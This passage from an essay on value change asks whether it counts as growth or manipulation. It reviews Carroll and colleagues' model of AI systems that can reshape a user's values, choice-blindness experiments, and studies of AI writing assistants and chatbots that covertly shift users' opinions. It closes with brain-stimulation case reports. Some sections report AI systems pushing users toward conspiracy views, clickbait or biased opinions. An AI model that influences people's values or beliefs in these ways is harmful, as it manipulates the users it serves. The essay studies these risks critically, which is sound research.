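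On his University of Bristol project page, Pettigrew compares his method to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level. The comparison helps to explain why weighted averages are a natural choice. But the scientists are all estimating the same quantity, and later measurements will show whose estimate was closest. If Vera's selves have no similar fact to estimate, no later evidence will show that she used the wrong weights.

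Pettigrew argues that morality sets some limits on how much weight people give to their past, present and future selves. The present self owes future selves some consideration because its decisions affect them. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Within these limits, people have a lot of freedom. A man could rationally adopt a child he doesn't now want, because he gives weight to the father he would become.

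This seems right for parenthood, but it can also favor an electrode. Suppose Vera gives her initial values 99% of the weight and counts both sets of values in both lives. The change still scores higher if the later self rates B at more than about 793 points a period. Unless ratings have an upper limit, a strong enough electrode can outweigh any initial self whose weight is less than 100%.

Pettigrew asks what it is rational for a person to choose for herself, so his formula doesn't have to identify manipulators. It might be rational for Vera to choose B and still wrong for anybody to push her into it, so a favourable average can't show that someone who pushed her was helping her grow.

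### Eight objectives for a machine that can change people

The question is more pressing when someone else makes the choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system that acts for a person and can influence her values. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The paper's dynamic-reward version has five parts.

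- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system does a when the world is in s and she is in θ.
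- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that action and its result in the world.

A person in one cognitive state can rate what the system does when she is in another. For example, a sober man can object to anyone serving him drinks once he is drunk, even though he will want them then. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is rated best from every cognitive state the person could reach.

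In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times and Bob starts in his natural state. If it does nothing each time, he stays in that state and his ratings total 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories each time, he rates the first at −100, but his values then change and he rates the other two at 100 each. Influencing him scores 100 by the values he holds at the time. With only two actions, influencing him would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20, so the system would leave him alone.

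Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give such a system.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Influences him, 100 against 30 | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Influences him, 300 against 30 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
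| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, 30 against −300 | It can lock in bad starting values |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Natural changes may be bad, and the system can't aim to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but his values must develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | It forbids even helpful influence |
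| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves the natural Bob alone but keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is | It allows quick influence and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the state chosen | Somebody has to choose the right state |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state Bob could reach | Leaves him alone | It may allow nothing except inaction |

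Serving a person's initial values doesn't guarantee that the person keeps them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he knows it may not make him happy. A system that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry, and living as a poet makes him hate it. The system keeps encouraging him because the young Derek would have wanted it to.

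ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate the system's conduct at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that no other passing policy can beat in some states without doing worse in others. If a system could give Ruth an electrode, its plans for her violin-playing friends would be unaffected, but even an offer to teach her a new sonata would need the approval of the Ruth who cares only about the pleasant feeling, though nobody intends to create that version of her.

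Planning further ahead can remove a system's incentive for some kinds of bad influence but create an incentive for others, so shortening the plan doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for simple cases with two sets of values and a permanent switch between them. If life after the switch scores higher on average than the best life without it, by the values held at the time, then a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch. Vera's new life scores 15 a period and her old one 10, so even if the change caused her 100 points of misery, the gains would make up for it after twenty periods. But a system that looks only one step ahead will offer people clickbait, because it ignores the disappointment that follows.

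Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, whose AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once a nudge has given her energy, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. If we think the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no objective that depends only on the model's structure can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, since the nudge could be paternalistic, but the argument holds as long as some pair of cases has the same structure and deserves different answers.

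Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either "err towards causing undesirable AI influence" or are overly risk-averse. They say this suggests that "a straightforward solution to the problems of changing preferences may not exist", but they do not prove that none exists. Designers will have to make difficult trade-offs between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which risks favouring inaction, and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, which risks causing bad influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how they change.

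In Carroll and colleagues' model, ratings apply to actions and their results in the world, so people can only indirectly express preferences about how their values change, such as an objection to hypnosis. Carroll and colleagues think letting people rate these changes explicitly may be useful. Such ratings would distinguish Bob from Diana if Bob objected to how he changed and Diana didn't, but they would record no objection from Helen, who approved of how she changed.

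### Limits on the path

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to limit how a person's preferences can change over time. Their system is designed to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, while meeting five conditions.

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is with the whole path when she judges it by her final preferences.
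- Bounded influence limits how far the system moves her preferences away from where a comparison policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make her factual beliefs less accurate, if her preferences depend on those beliefs.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest to measure, at least for predictions. If Helen says there is a 90% chance that she will still be in her quartet next year and she leaves, the squared error is 0.9², or 0.81. Researchers could check whether such errors grow while she uses the system. They could also estimate the system's average influence by choosing an alternative and a measure of distance between preferences, then randomly assigning people to the system or the alternative.

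The other conditions are harder to measure. To test for coherence, researchers have to find out separately what a person's wants and her deeper values would lead her to do. A survey can ask whether she endorses her path, but researchers must decide which parts of it she could realistically have changed. Existing measures of empowerment estimate how much people's actions affect the situations they reach. Kanwal and Tran also want to include the beliefs and preferences a person could still develop, but they don't give a precise limit for this condition, although they do for the other four.

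Helen at fifty meets the coherence and endorsement conditions as easily as she passed the earlier tests of this kind, and she needn't believe anything false. Only the bounded influence and empowerment conditions could count strongly against what happened to her, and in the version where nobody steered her, there is no influence to detect.

The details of Kanwal and Tran's bound matter in the version with the scheming drug company. They limit both the distance between the two paths at each moment and the sum of those distances over time. The first limit measures how far apart the paths are, although they describe it as a limit on speed. It can therefore catch slow drift that a limit on how fast the paths separate would miss, as the auditors did when they stopped resetting their baseline.

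Over a long enough life, the limit on the sum forbids the system to cause any lasting change, good or bad, unless the limit grows with time. Suppose the limit is 100, and the company moves Helen one point further each month from the course she would otherwise have taken. She exceeds the limit in the fourteenth month, when the distances add up to 105. If the company instead moved her by a single point and she stayed there, she would still exceed it after 101 months.

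The formula also compares average preferences, so influences in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an uncle tosses a coin to decide whether his niece hears the stories about family loyalty first or the stories about impartiality. In the earlier model of such stories, she ends up at 2 or at −2, each with probability one half. Her average position is 0, the same as if the stories had left her undecided. The formula therefore gives an influence of zero, even though the uncle is certain to have given her a settled principle. A measure that compared the full distribution of outcomes would detect his influence.

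*Constructive Alignment*, a version from July 2026, keeps both limits and says that the right comparison depends on cultural and developmental context. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. This is reasonable, but it means somebody has already decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that comparing a person with how she would have developed without intervention works badly if she was already heading for addiction or violence. In their view, the model can't settle what a system should do until someone says which changes count as improvements. Their conditions can restrain the system only after that decision.

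### Finding out what has changed

All these models also need information about what people value, which systems usually infer from choices. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that a small mistake in what a system infers can have very bad results. In their example, a system can reach a goal with a large reward M only by passing through a step with a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, it must wait a long time with no reward. Suppose the system has learned to assign the step itself a reward of M/20, because people choose it on the way to the goal. If the wait is long enough, the system maximizes its learned reward by staying on the step forever. The person then gets a reward of −1 in every period, which is the worst possible average.

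Nobody's values change in this example, but the same confusion could mislead a system that tracks value change. If a tired violist keeps choosing quiet evenings so that she can play well the next day, the system may infer that she values quiet for its own sake. It may then steer her towards Helen's life in a mistaken attempt to serve her initial values. If she stops choosing quiet evenings because she learns that naps work better, the system may record a change in her values when only her beliefs have changed.

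*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral choices shift gradually while researchers are collecting them. Some may have stopped weighing all the information in front of them. Others may have worked out what they think by choosing, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. The paper suggests weighting answers differently when a change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate random error when the answers are merely unstable. Either adjustment is straightforward once researchers know why the answers changed, but two people can give the same sequence of answers for different reasons.

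## Experiments and surveys on endorsement after influence

Researchers usually have to guess why someone's answers change in ordinary life. An experimenter who causes the change knows its source and can ask the person to explain or defend the new answer. If people sincerely stand by an answer they got through a trick, their approval can't show that they reached it by thinking.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

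Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if we count people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People caught the switch more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

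Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations can't have been true, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Others described the woman originally chosen, as when somebody holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile.

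Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. They did not follow up with participants. Later experiments, by members of the same team and by other researchers, found the effect with jam and tea, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) extended the research to younger people. The effect therefore seems solid, though a preference between two strangers' faces is very different from a value.

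### Reversed moral statements

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with twelve statements. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. As people turned the pages of the questionnaire, a lightly glued slip of paper came away and uncovered new versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that such monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

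The experimenters asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, after reversing two of the three. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either at the time or in the interview afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. 53% of participants argued for the opposite of an original answer so clearly that three raters, who didn't know the original answer, all placed them on the new side. People who said they had strong moral opinions caught no more reversals than anyone else. Participants missed about 31% of reversals even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale.

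Some participants may have noticed that their answers had been reversed and kept quiet out of politeness, especially since the experimenter summed up each reversed answer by saying "so you do agree that..." before asking about it. Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy to speak up by telling people that nobody would judge their opinions. In the interview they asked increasingly direct questions and finally revealed the trick, by which point a participant had more reason to claim she had noticed than to hide it. But participants could go along with a summary without quite believing it, and we can't tell from the experiment how many would still have held the new opinion an hour later, because the experimenters told everyone the truth right away.

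### A week later

In two experiments reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before telling participants that some of their answers had been altered. In the first, 140 people on a university campus used a tablet to rate their agreement with twelve political statements from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The tablet had moved two of these across the midpoint, so that agreement looked like disagreement or the reverse. Half the participants only read out the answers, and the other half also gave their reasons. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

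Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original answer.

| Type of answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
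| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered but corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

These figures overstate the trick's effect. People tended to accept alterations to opinions they held less confidently, and such opinions may cross the midpoint even without the trick. Because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, a fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those people corrected. By this measure, the trick moved attitudes by about 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. That is a modest effect, but it came from a single false report of what the person had said.

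Giving reasons strengthened the change. In combined estimates from both experiments, people who accepted an altered answer and had to explain it moved about 30 points within minutes, while those who only read it out moved about 20. A week later the shifts were about 20 and 10 points. The earlier *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) studied how preferences for faces shifted after a switch, and Strandberg and colleagues report that this effect had gone by the following week. Perhaps people remember an argument better than a face, although those who spent longer explaining an accepted answer did not change more.

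This complicates any test that asks a person to reflect on a new value and defend it, because defending the value can be part of what makes her hold it. We have been treating Helen's reflection on each of her adjustments as a point in her favour, but she may have become attached to quiet evenings partly by explaining to herself why she liked them. It might be better to ask her to argue the other side, or to show her what she wrote at thirty about the quartet.

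The participants also approved of their new answers without knowing where they came from, so we can't tell from the follow-up ratings whether the answers would pass Christman's test, which counts a value as a person's own if she would not reject it after learning how she came to hold it. An experimenter could apply the test by revealing the trick, showing people their original marks and asking for one more rating a month later. Some would presumably return to their original answers. Others might keep the new ones because they found the arguments they had been led to make for state schools convincing. That would be hard to call simply manipulation, since their false belief was about their own earlier answers and the arguments could be sound.

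### Why an attitude may be shallower than a value

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to dismiss these results by saying that anyone who can defend both sides of a question within ten minutes never had a real opinion about it, because that would mean about half of Swedes have no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also resist blaming the rating scale, since researchers routinely draw conclusions from much smaller differences on similar scales.

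A person can change her answer to a survey without changing what she cares about. Suppose a woman values both privacy and safety. When asked to defend a ban on monitoring email, she thinks of her letters to her sister, and when asked to defend allowing it, she thinks of a bombing in the news. She may be sincere both times and care about privacy and safety as much as before, because the request only changed which of them she had in mind. To find a change in her values, researchers would have to see her give up something for safety that she wouldn't have given up before, in matters nobody had asked her to discuss.

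People's broad commitments can evidently survive many changes of mind about particular policies. In both of Strandberg's experiments, the unaltered answers hardly changed in a week. Strandberg and colleagues also cite research from 1990 in which people's party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* brings together choice-blindness studies from close to real elections and examines effects on voting intentions. Voting intentions are closer to action than a mark on a scale, but a vote can also change without any change in values.

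Hall and colleagues suggest, more kindly, that people who argue for a reversed answer may be showing the flexibility that complicated questions call for. If so, choice blindness is partly evidence of the openness that moral growth requires. A test that rewarded people for never changing an answer would favour fanatics, but the same openness also makes people easier to mislead.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

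Millions of people now write with software that suggests the next few words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

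In a survey immediately after the writing, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by the usual conventions. Among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10% of those it agreed with. The researchers asked about people's earlier views only after the writing, so the division between these two groups is rough. They also chose a topic on which few people would have entrenched opinions, and they did no follow-up.

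In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published research on whether AI autocomplete suggestions change what writers think. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the new information can't have been the whole cause.

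The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their attitudes moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not change. Some participants received a warning beforehand that the assistant was biased, and others learned this immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted any less.

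This result counts against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's claim that people who know about an influence can simply take it into account, which they used to defend their definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and denied that the assistant had affected them. A warning about bias is of little use to people who think it applies only to others, and it doesn't show them how far their views have moved. Showing participants their own answers from weeks earlier, which the second experiment had collected, might work better.

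The explanation given afterwards comes fairly close to Christman's test, because people learned something discreditable about the source and kept the attitude. But this is hard to interpret, because they might have endorsed their new view despite its origin or never connected it with the assistant. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask them directly whether they thought the assistant had changed their mind, and what they thought of that.

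Small average shifts can matter a lot to a society. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports Naaman saying that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to flip an election. This is a reason to worry about biased assistants even if no user comes to care about anything new.

### Moral ratings after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* makes the most direct claim to have changed moral values, based on a much smaller experiment with 53 participants in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned after about two weeks. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics.

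The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 who returned, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. In the strict condition, for which only 26 people had suitable ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. The persuasive chatbot had much less consistent effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the offenders, so it may not have changed the participants' moral outlook very deeply.

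Ratings also vary a little from day to day, and a person who gives an unusually high rating today will tend to give a lower one next time, whether or not anybody talks to her. Since the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, this tendency would look like persuasion. The neutral condition is only a partial check, because it mixed high and low first ratings, and their movements towards the middle would largely cancel out. The researchers say a further analysis ruled this explanation out. It would be simpler to choose the direction of persuasion at random, or to compare scenarios that began with the same rating. Until somebody repeats the experiment on a larger scale, it gives some reason to think a short conversation can have effects lasting two weeks, but little idea of how large they are.

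The participants rated the two chatbots similarly, but this is only indirect evidence that they noticed nothing, since people can find someone agreeable and still know that he is trying to persuade them.

### Persuasion by facts

Influencing people by giving them evidence should be easier to defend than tricking them or giving them a biased writing tool. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that personalised conversations with GPT-4 could lastingly reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. If people changed their minds because the model told them relevant facts, this looks more like learning than manipulation. But this is a change in belief, which need not change anyone's values.

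*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations meant to persuade them lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate change in attitude.

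The researchers gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral outlook did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

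Participants therefore seem to have responded to what looked like evidence, as we would hope. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A listener who hears twenty-five claims in nine minutes can't check them, so a conversation full of false claims seems to her much like one full of true ones. She is using her reason in both cases, but whether she has learned anything depends on whether the claims are true, and we can't determine that from her approval.

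We could combine the two kinds of study into a better test. After persuading people with a mixture of true and false claims, researchers could tell them which were false and measure their attitudes again. People who had weighed the evidence should move back by roughly as much as the false claims had moved them. If their attitudes stayed the same, as they did among participants who learned that their writing assistant was biased, we should doubt that the new attitudes rested on evidence.

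### Whether people would leave the experience machine

These experiments all change something and then ask people whether they approve. Surveys about the experience machine ask people to judge an entire imagined life, and they show how approval can depend on where a person starts. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer, asking people to suppose that they were already in the machine and could leave. Most people should choose to leave if refusing to plug in expresses a preference for reality, but many should choose to stay if it partly expresses status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever one already has.

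Together, the two versions could separate status quo bias from a preference for reality. Suppose 80% of one group refuse to enter and 50% of another would leave. Let s be the share of people who keep whatever life they have, and r the share of everyone else who prefer reality. Then s + (1 − s)r = 0.8 and (1 − s)r = 0.5, so s is 30% and r is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. On these invented figures, status quo bias accounts for a large part of the refusals, but most people without the bias choose reality.

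The calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in where they start, but they may differ in other ways. A woman who learns that she has spent her life in the machine has a husband and friends there, and wanting to keep them is more than inertia. She also needs to know what awaits her outside, because someone whose real body is in prison has an ordinary reason to stay. Asking people to choose for a stranger who has lived in neither place would avoid some of these problems, but people may be more cautious with a stranger's life than with their own.

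If people do favour their present condition, they will judge a change too harshly beforehand and too kindly afterwards. That is a reason to discount somewhat both Ruth's verdict on the electrode at thirty, before she had it, and her verdict at fifty, when she had it. We can't tell from this bias alone how much to discount them, and her horror at thirty plainly has other sources as well.

### Judging the true self and the wiser value

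Some surveys ask outsiders to judge a change instead. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people tend to describe changes they approve of as a return to someone's true self. If a hired killer becomes a pacifist, admirers of pacifism will say he has found out who he really was. If Gandhi becomes a killer, they will say something has corrupted him. These judgements distinguish the two changes, which the men's own approval of each step could not do. But they do so by assessing where each man ends up, and people with the opposite values could say that the killer was corrupted and Gandhi found his true self.

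This should make us more careful with thought experiments about whether a person's values are their own. Sweet Sally was gentle until psychologists gave her a killer's values, and most readers feel strongly that the new values aren't hers, perhaps partly because they disapprove of murder. Suppose the psychologists had instead given Sally's gentle values to the murderous Chuck in the same way. A reader who is less sure that Chuck's new values are foreign to him has let her opinion of the values affect her judgement about whose they are.

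A survey could separate the effect of how a person's values change from the effect of whether the new values are good. It could describe four cases, in which a person acquires good or bad values through reflection or surgery, and ask whether the new values reflect the person's true self. If only the method affected the answers, people's idea of the true self might be useful for judging how a change came about. Researchers would learn little beyond which values people already approve of if only the merit of the values mattered. Most likely both would matter, and researchers could at least estimate how much.

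In a 2024 proposal for aligning AI with human values, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman openly asked participants to judge which of two values was wiser. Unlike a person whose values have changed, outside judges can compare that person's values at thirty and at fifty without holding only one of the two sets. Asking openly for a judgment also avoids presenting a moral opinion as a discovery about who someone is.

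Majority judgments about which values are wiser can still form a cycle. Suppose three judges rank loyalty, honesty and mercy from wisest to least wise. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks honesty first, then mercy, then loyalty, and the third ranks mercy first, then loyalty, then honesty. Two of the three think loyalty wiser than honesty, two think honesty wiser than mercy, and two think mercy wiser than loyalty. Someone who kept switching to the value that most judges considered wiser would end up back at their original value, with majority approval at every step.

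Asking which value is wiser also leaves out how a person came to hold it. Most judges might well think Noah's concern for strangers is wiser than his earlier indifference, but that would not excuse the surgeon.

### From a fortnight to twenty years

The longest follow-up in the persuasion experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here was a month, which makes it very hard to say anything about changes like Helen's. Suppose a conversation moves a woman 10 points on a 100-point scale and 4 of them remain a month later, roughly the proportion that Hackenburg and colleagues found. She has one such conversation every month, always pushing the same way. If each effect keeps shrinking by 60% a month, her total shift never exceeds 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If the 4 points that survive the first month are permanent, she will have moved 54 points straight after the twelfth conversation. The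 one-month figures are consistent with both outcomes. We also can't tell from them whether later conversations would work as well as the first, or whether she would grow bored or begin to resist.

Longer experiments would settle some of this, but researchers can't ethically try to make people stop loving their children or randomly assign them to twenty years in a community that discourages doubt. They choose milder subjects, such as fracking, and tell participants the truth at the end. As a result, they are least able to experiment on the values that matter most for telling growth from manipulation.

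Even a perfect record of someone's attitudes would not show whether anyone had wronged her. A teacher and an advertiser might produce the same changes in attitude over twenty years, with the same rate of approval at every point, and the teacher's pupil might notice no more of what was happening than the advertiser's customer. To judge the two differently, we would have to look at what each of them did and decide which of those actions are acceptable.

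## Case reports of people with brain stimulation

Surgeons have implanted electrodes in many thousands of people to treat chronic pain, Parkinson's disease and mental illness, and in some of them the current changed what they wanted. These patients are the nearest real cases to human wireheading, since no ethics committee would let an experimenter give volunteers an electrode like Ruth's, though most wanted relief from an illness rather than bliss. Doctors wrote down what these patients asked for, and could sometimes ask again after changing the settings.

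### What the rats wanted

According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the research began by chance when Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had received a pulse of current in its brain. X-rays suggested that the tip of the electrode was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, but nobody definitively verified this.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then tested rats in a box with a lever. In the design that NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes, each press sent current into the rat's brain during three hours of testing and did nothing during another half hour. The experimenters recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Rats with electrodes in the septal area pressed steadily with the current as their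 only reward. Olds and Milner called the current's control over the rats "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward".

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats stepped on a pedal that did nothing about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. When the pedal stimulated the back of the hypothalamus, they often pressed it 5,000 times an hour, and at one site in the midbrain they reached 7,000. To get the stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet more painfully than hungry rats would tolerate for food. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

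Only some of these sites make a rat unable to stop pressing, as in the popular picture. A rat with an electrode in the septal area might press the pedal about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. In an early survey of 76 electrode positions, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 had no effect on their motivation.

The rats' pressing rates measure how strongly they wanted the current, which may differ from how much they enjoyed it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have since distinguished "wanting", the pull of a reward and its cues, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* summarises their work, wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that use the chemical dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that don't need it.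 An electrode could therefore make an animal work very hard for something it hardly enjoys.

Whether stimulation causes pleasure or only craving matters for the hedonist defence of wireheading. A hedonist can defend a device that gives people enormous pleasure, but has no reason to defend one that only makes them crave more current. The difference also matters for tests of endorsement, because a patient who asks for a higher setting may be expressing a craving.

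Human cases suggest that what a person wants can also change. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who received brain stimulation and the drug L-dopa. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time her enthusiasm narrowed into a lasting addiction to shopping. According to the review, stimulation at first makes many things attractive, and experience then ties the wanting to a few of them. The drug may have contributed, so we can't attribute the whole change to stimulation. But if the review is right, what she came to crave depended partly on what happened to be around her.

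### Patients with a switch of their own

In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath's group at Tulane University gave people similar controls. In an experiment published in *Science* in 1963, they implanted electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain and labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive". He had a lever and a button, each of which sent current to one electrode. During the experiment, the researchers changed which electrodes the controls activated and varied the stimulation. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses the experiment as its clear example of mind control and places it in the "murkier past" of brain stimulation.

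The man made every press himself, but the researchers decided what each press would do to him and could change it without moving the lever, so counting his choices would overstate his control. They were following studies in which they or others had predictably controlled animals, from rats to dolphins, by linking stimulation to what the animals did. Controlling the presses protected him about as much as controlling each purchase would protect Helen if the drug company had planned her whole course.

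A later patient had far more control over the stimulation. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in the right side of her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current with a dial, and she found that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. According to a passage from the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current.

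Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, says that the stimulation felt so good that the woman ignored every other discomfort. But according to the case report, her compulsive use in the last two years came with frequent anxiety attacks, a feeling of detachment from herself, and almost complete inactivity. She may have enjoyed the stimulation very much at first and less later, while wanting it as strongly as ever. That would fit Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking, though one patient can't confirm it.

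She sometimes begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. So unlike Ruth, she still had concerns that gave her reason not to use it, and some of the time she resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

Her case suggests that switching the device off may not reveal a person's real opinion. She asked for it back during the breaks, so stopping the current evidently did not return her to the outlook she had before the operation. A doctor could have got different answers from her depending on when he asked.

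The case is also a problem for a simple test of whether a person can correct course, because the woman could turn the current down whenever she liked but mostly turned it up. It might have helped her to agree, during one of her requests for limits, that someone else would keep the device for several months and ignore her demands. Whether her family would have been right to enforce that agreement depends on why her requests for limits should outweigh her later demands. Her worry about her family and her health seems a better reason than the fact that the requests came first.

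### A patient who asked to be a little happier

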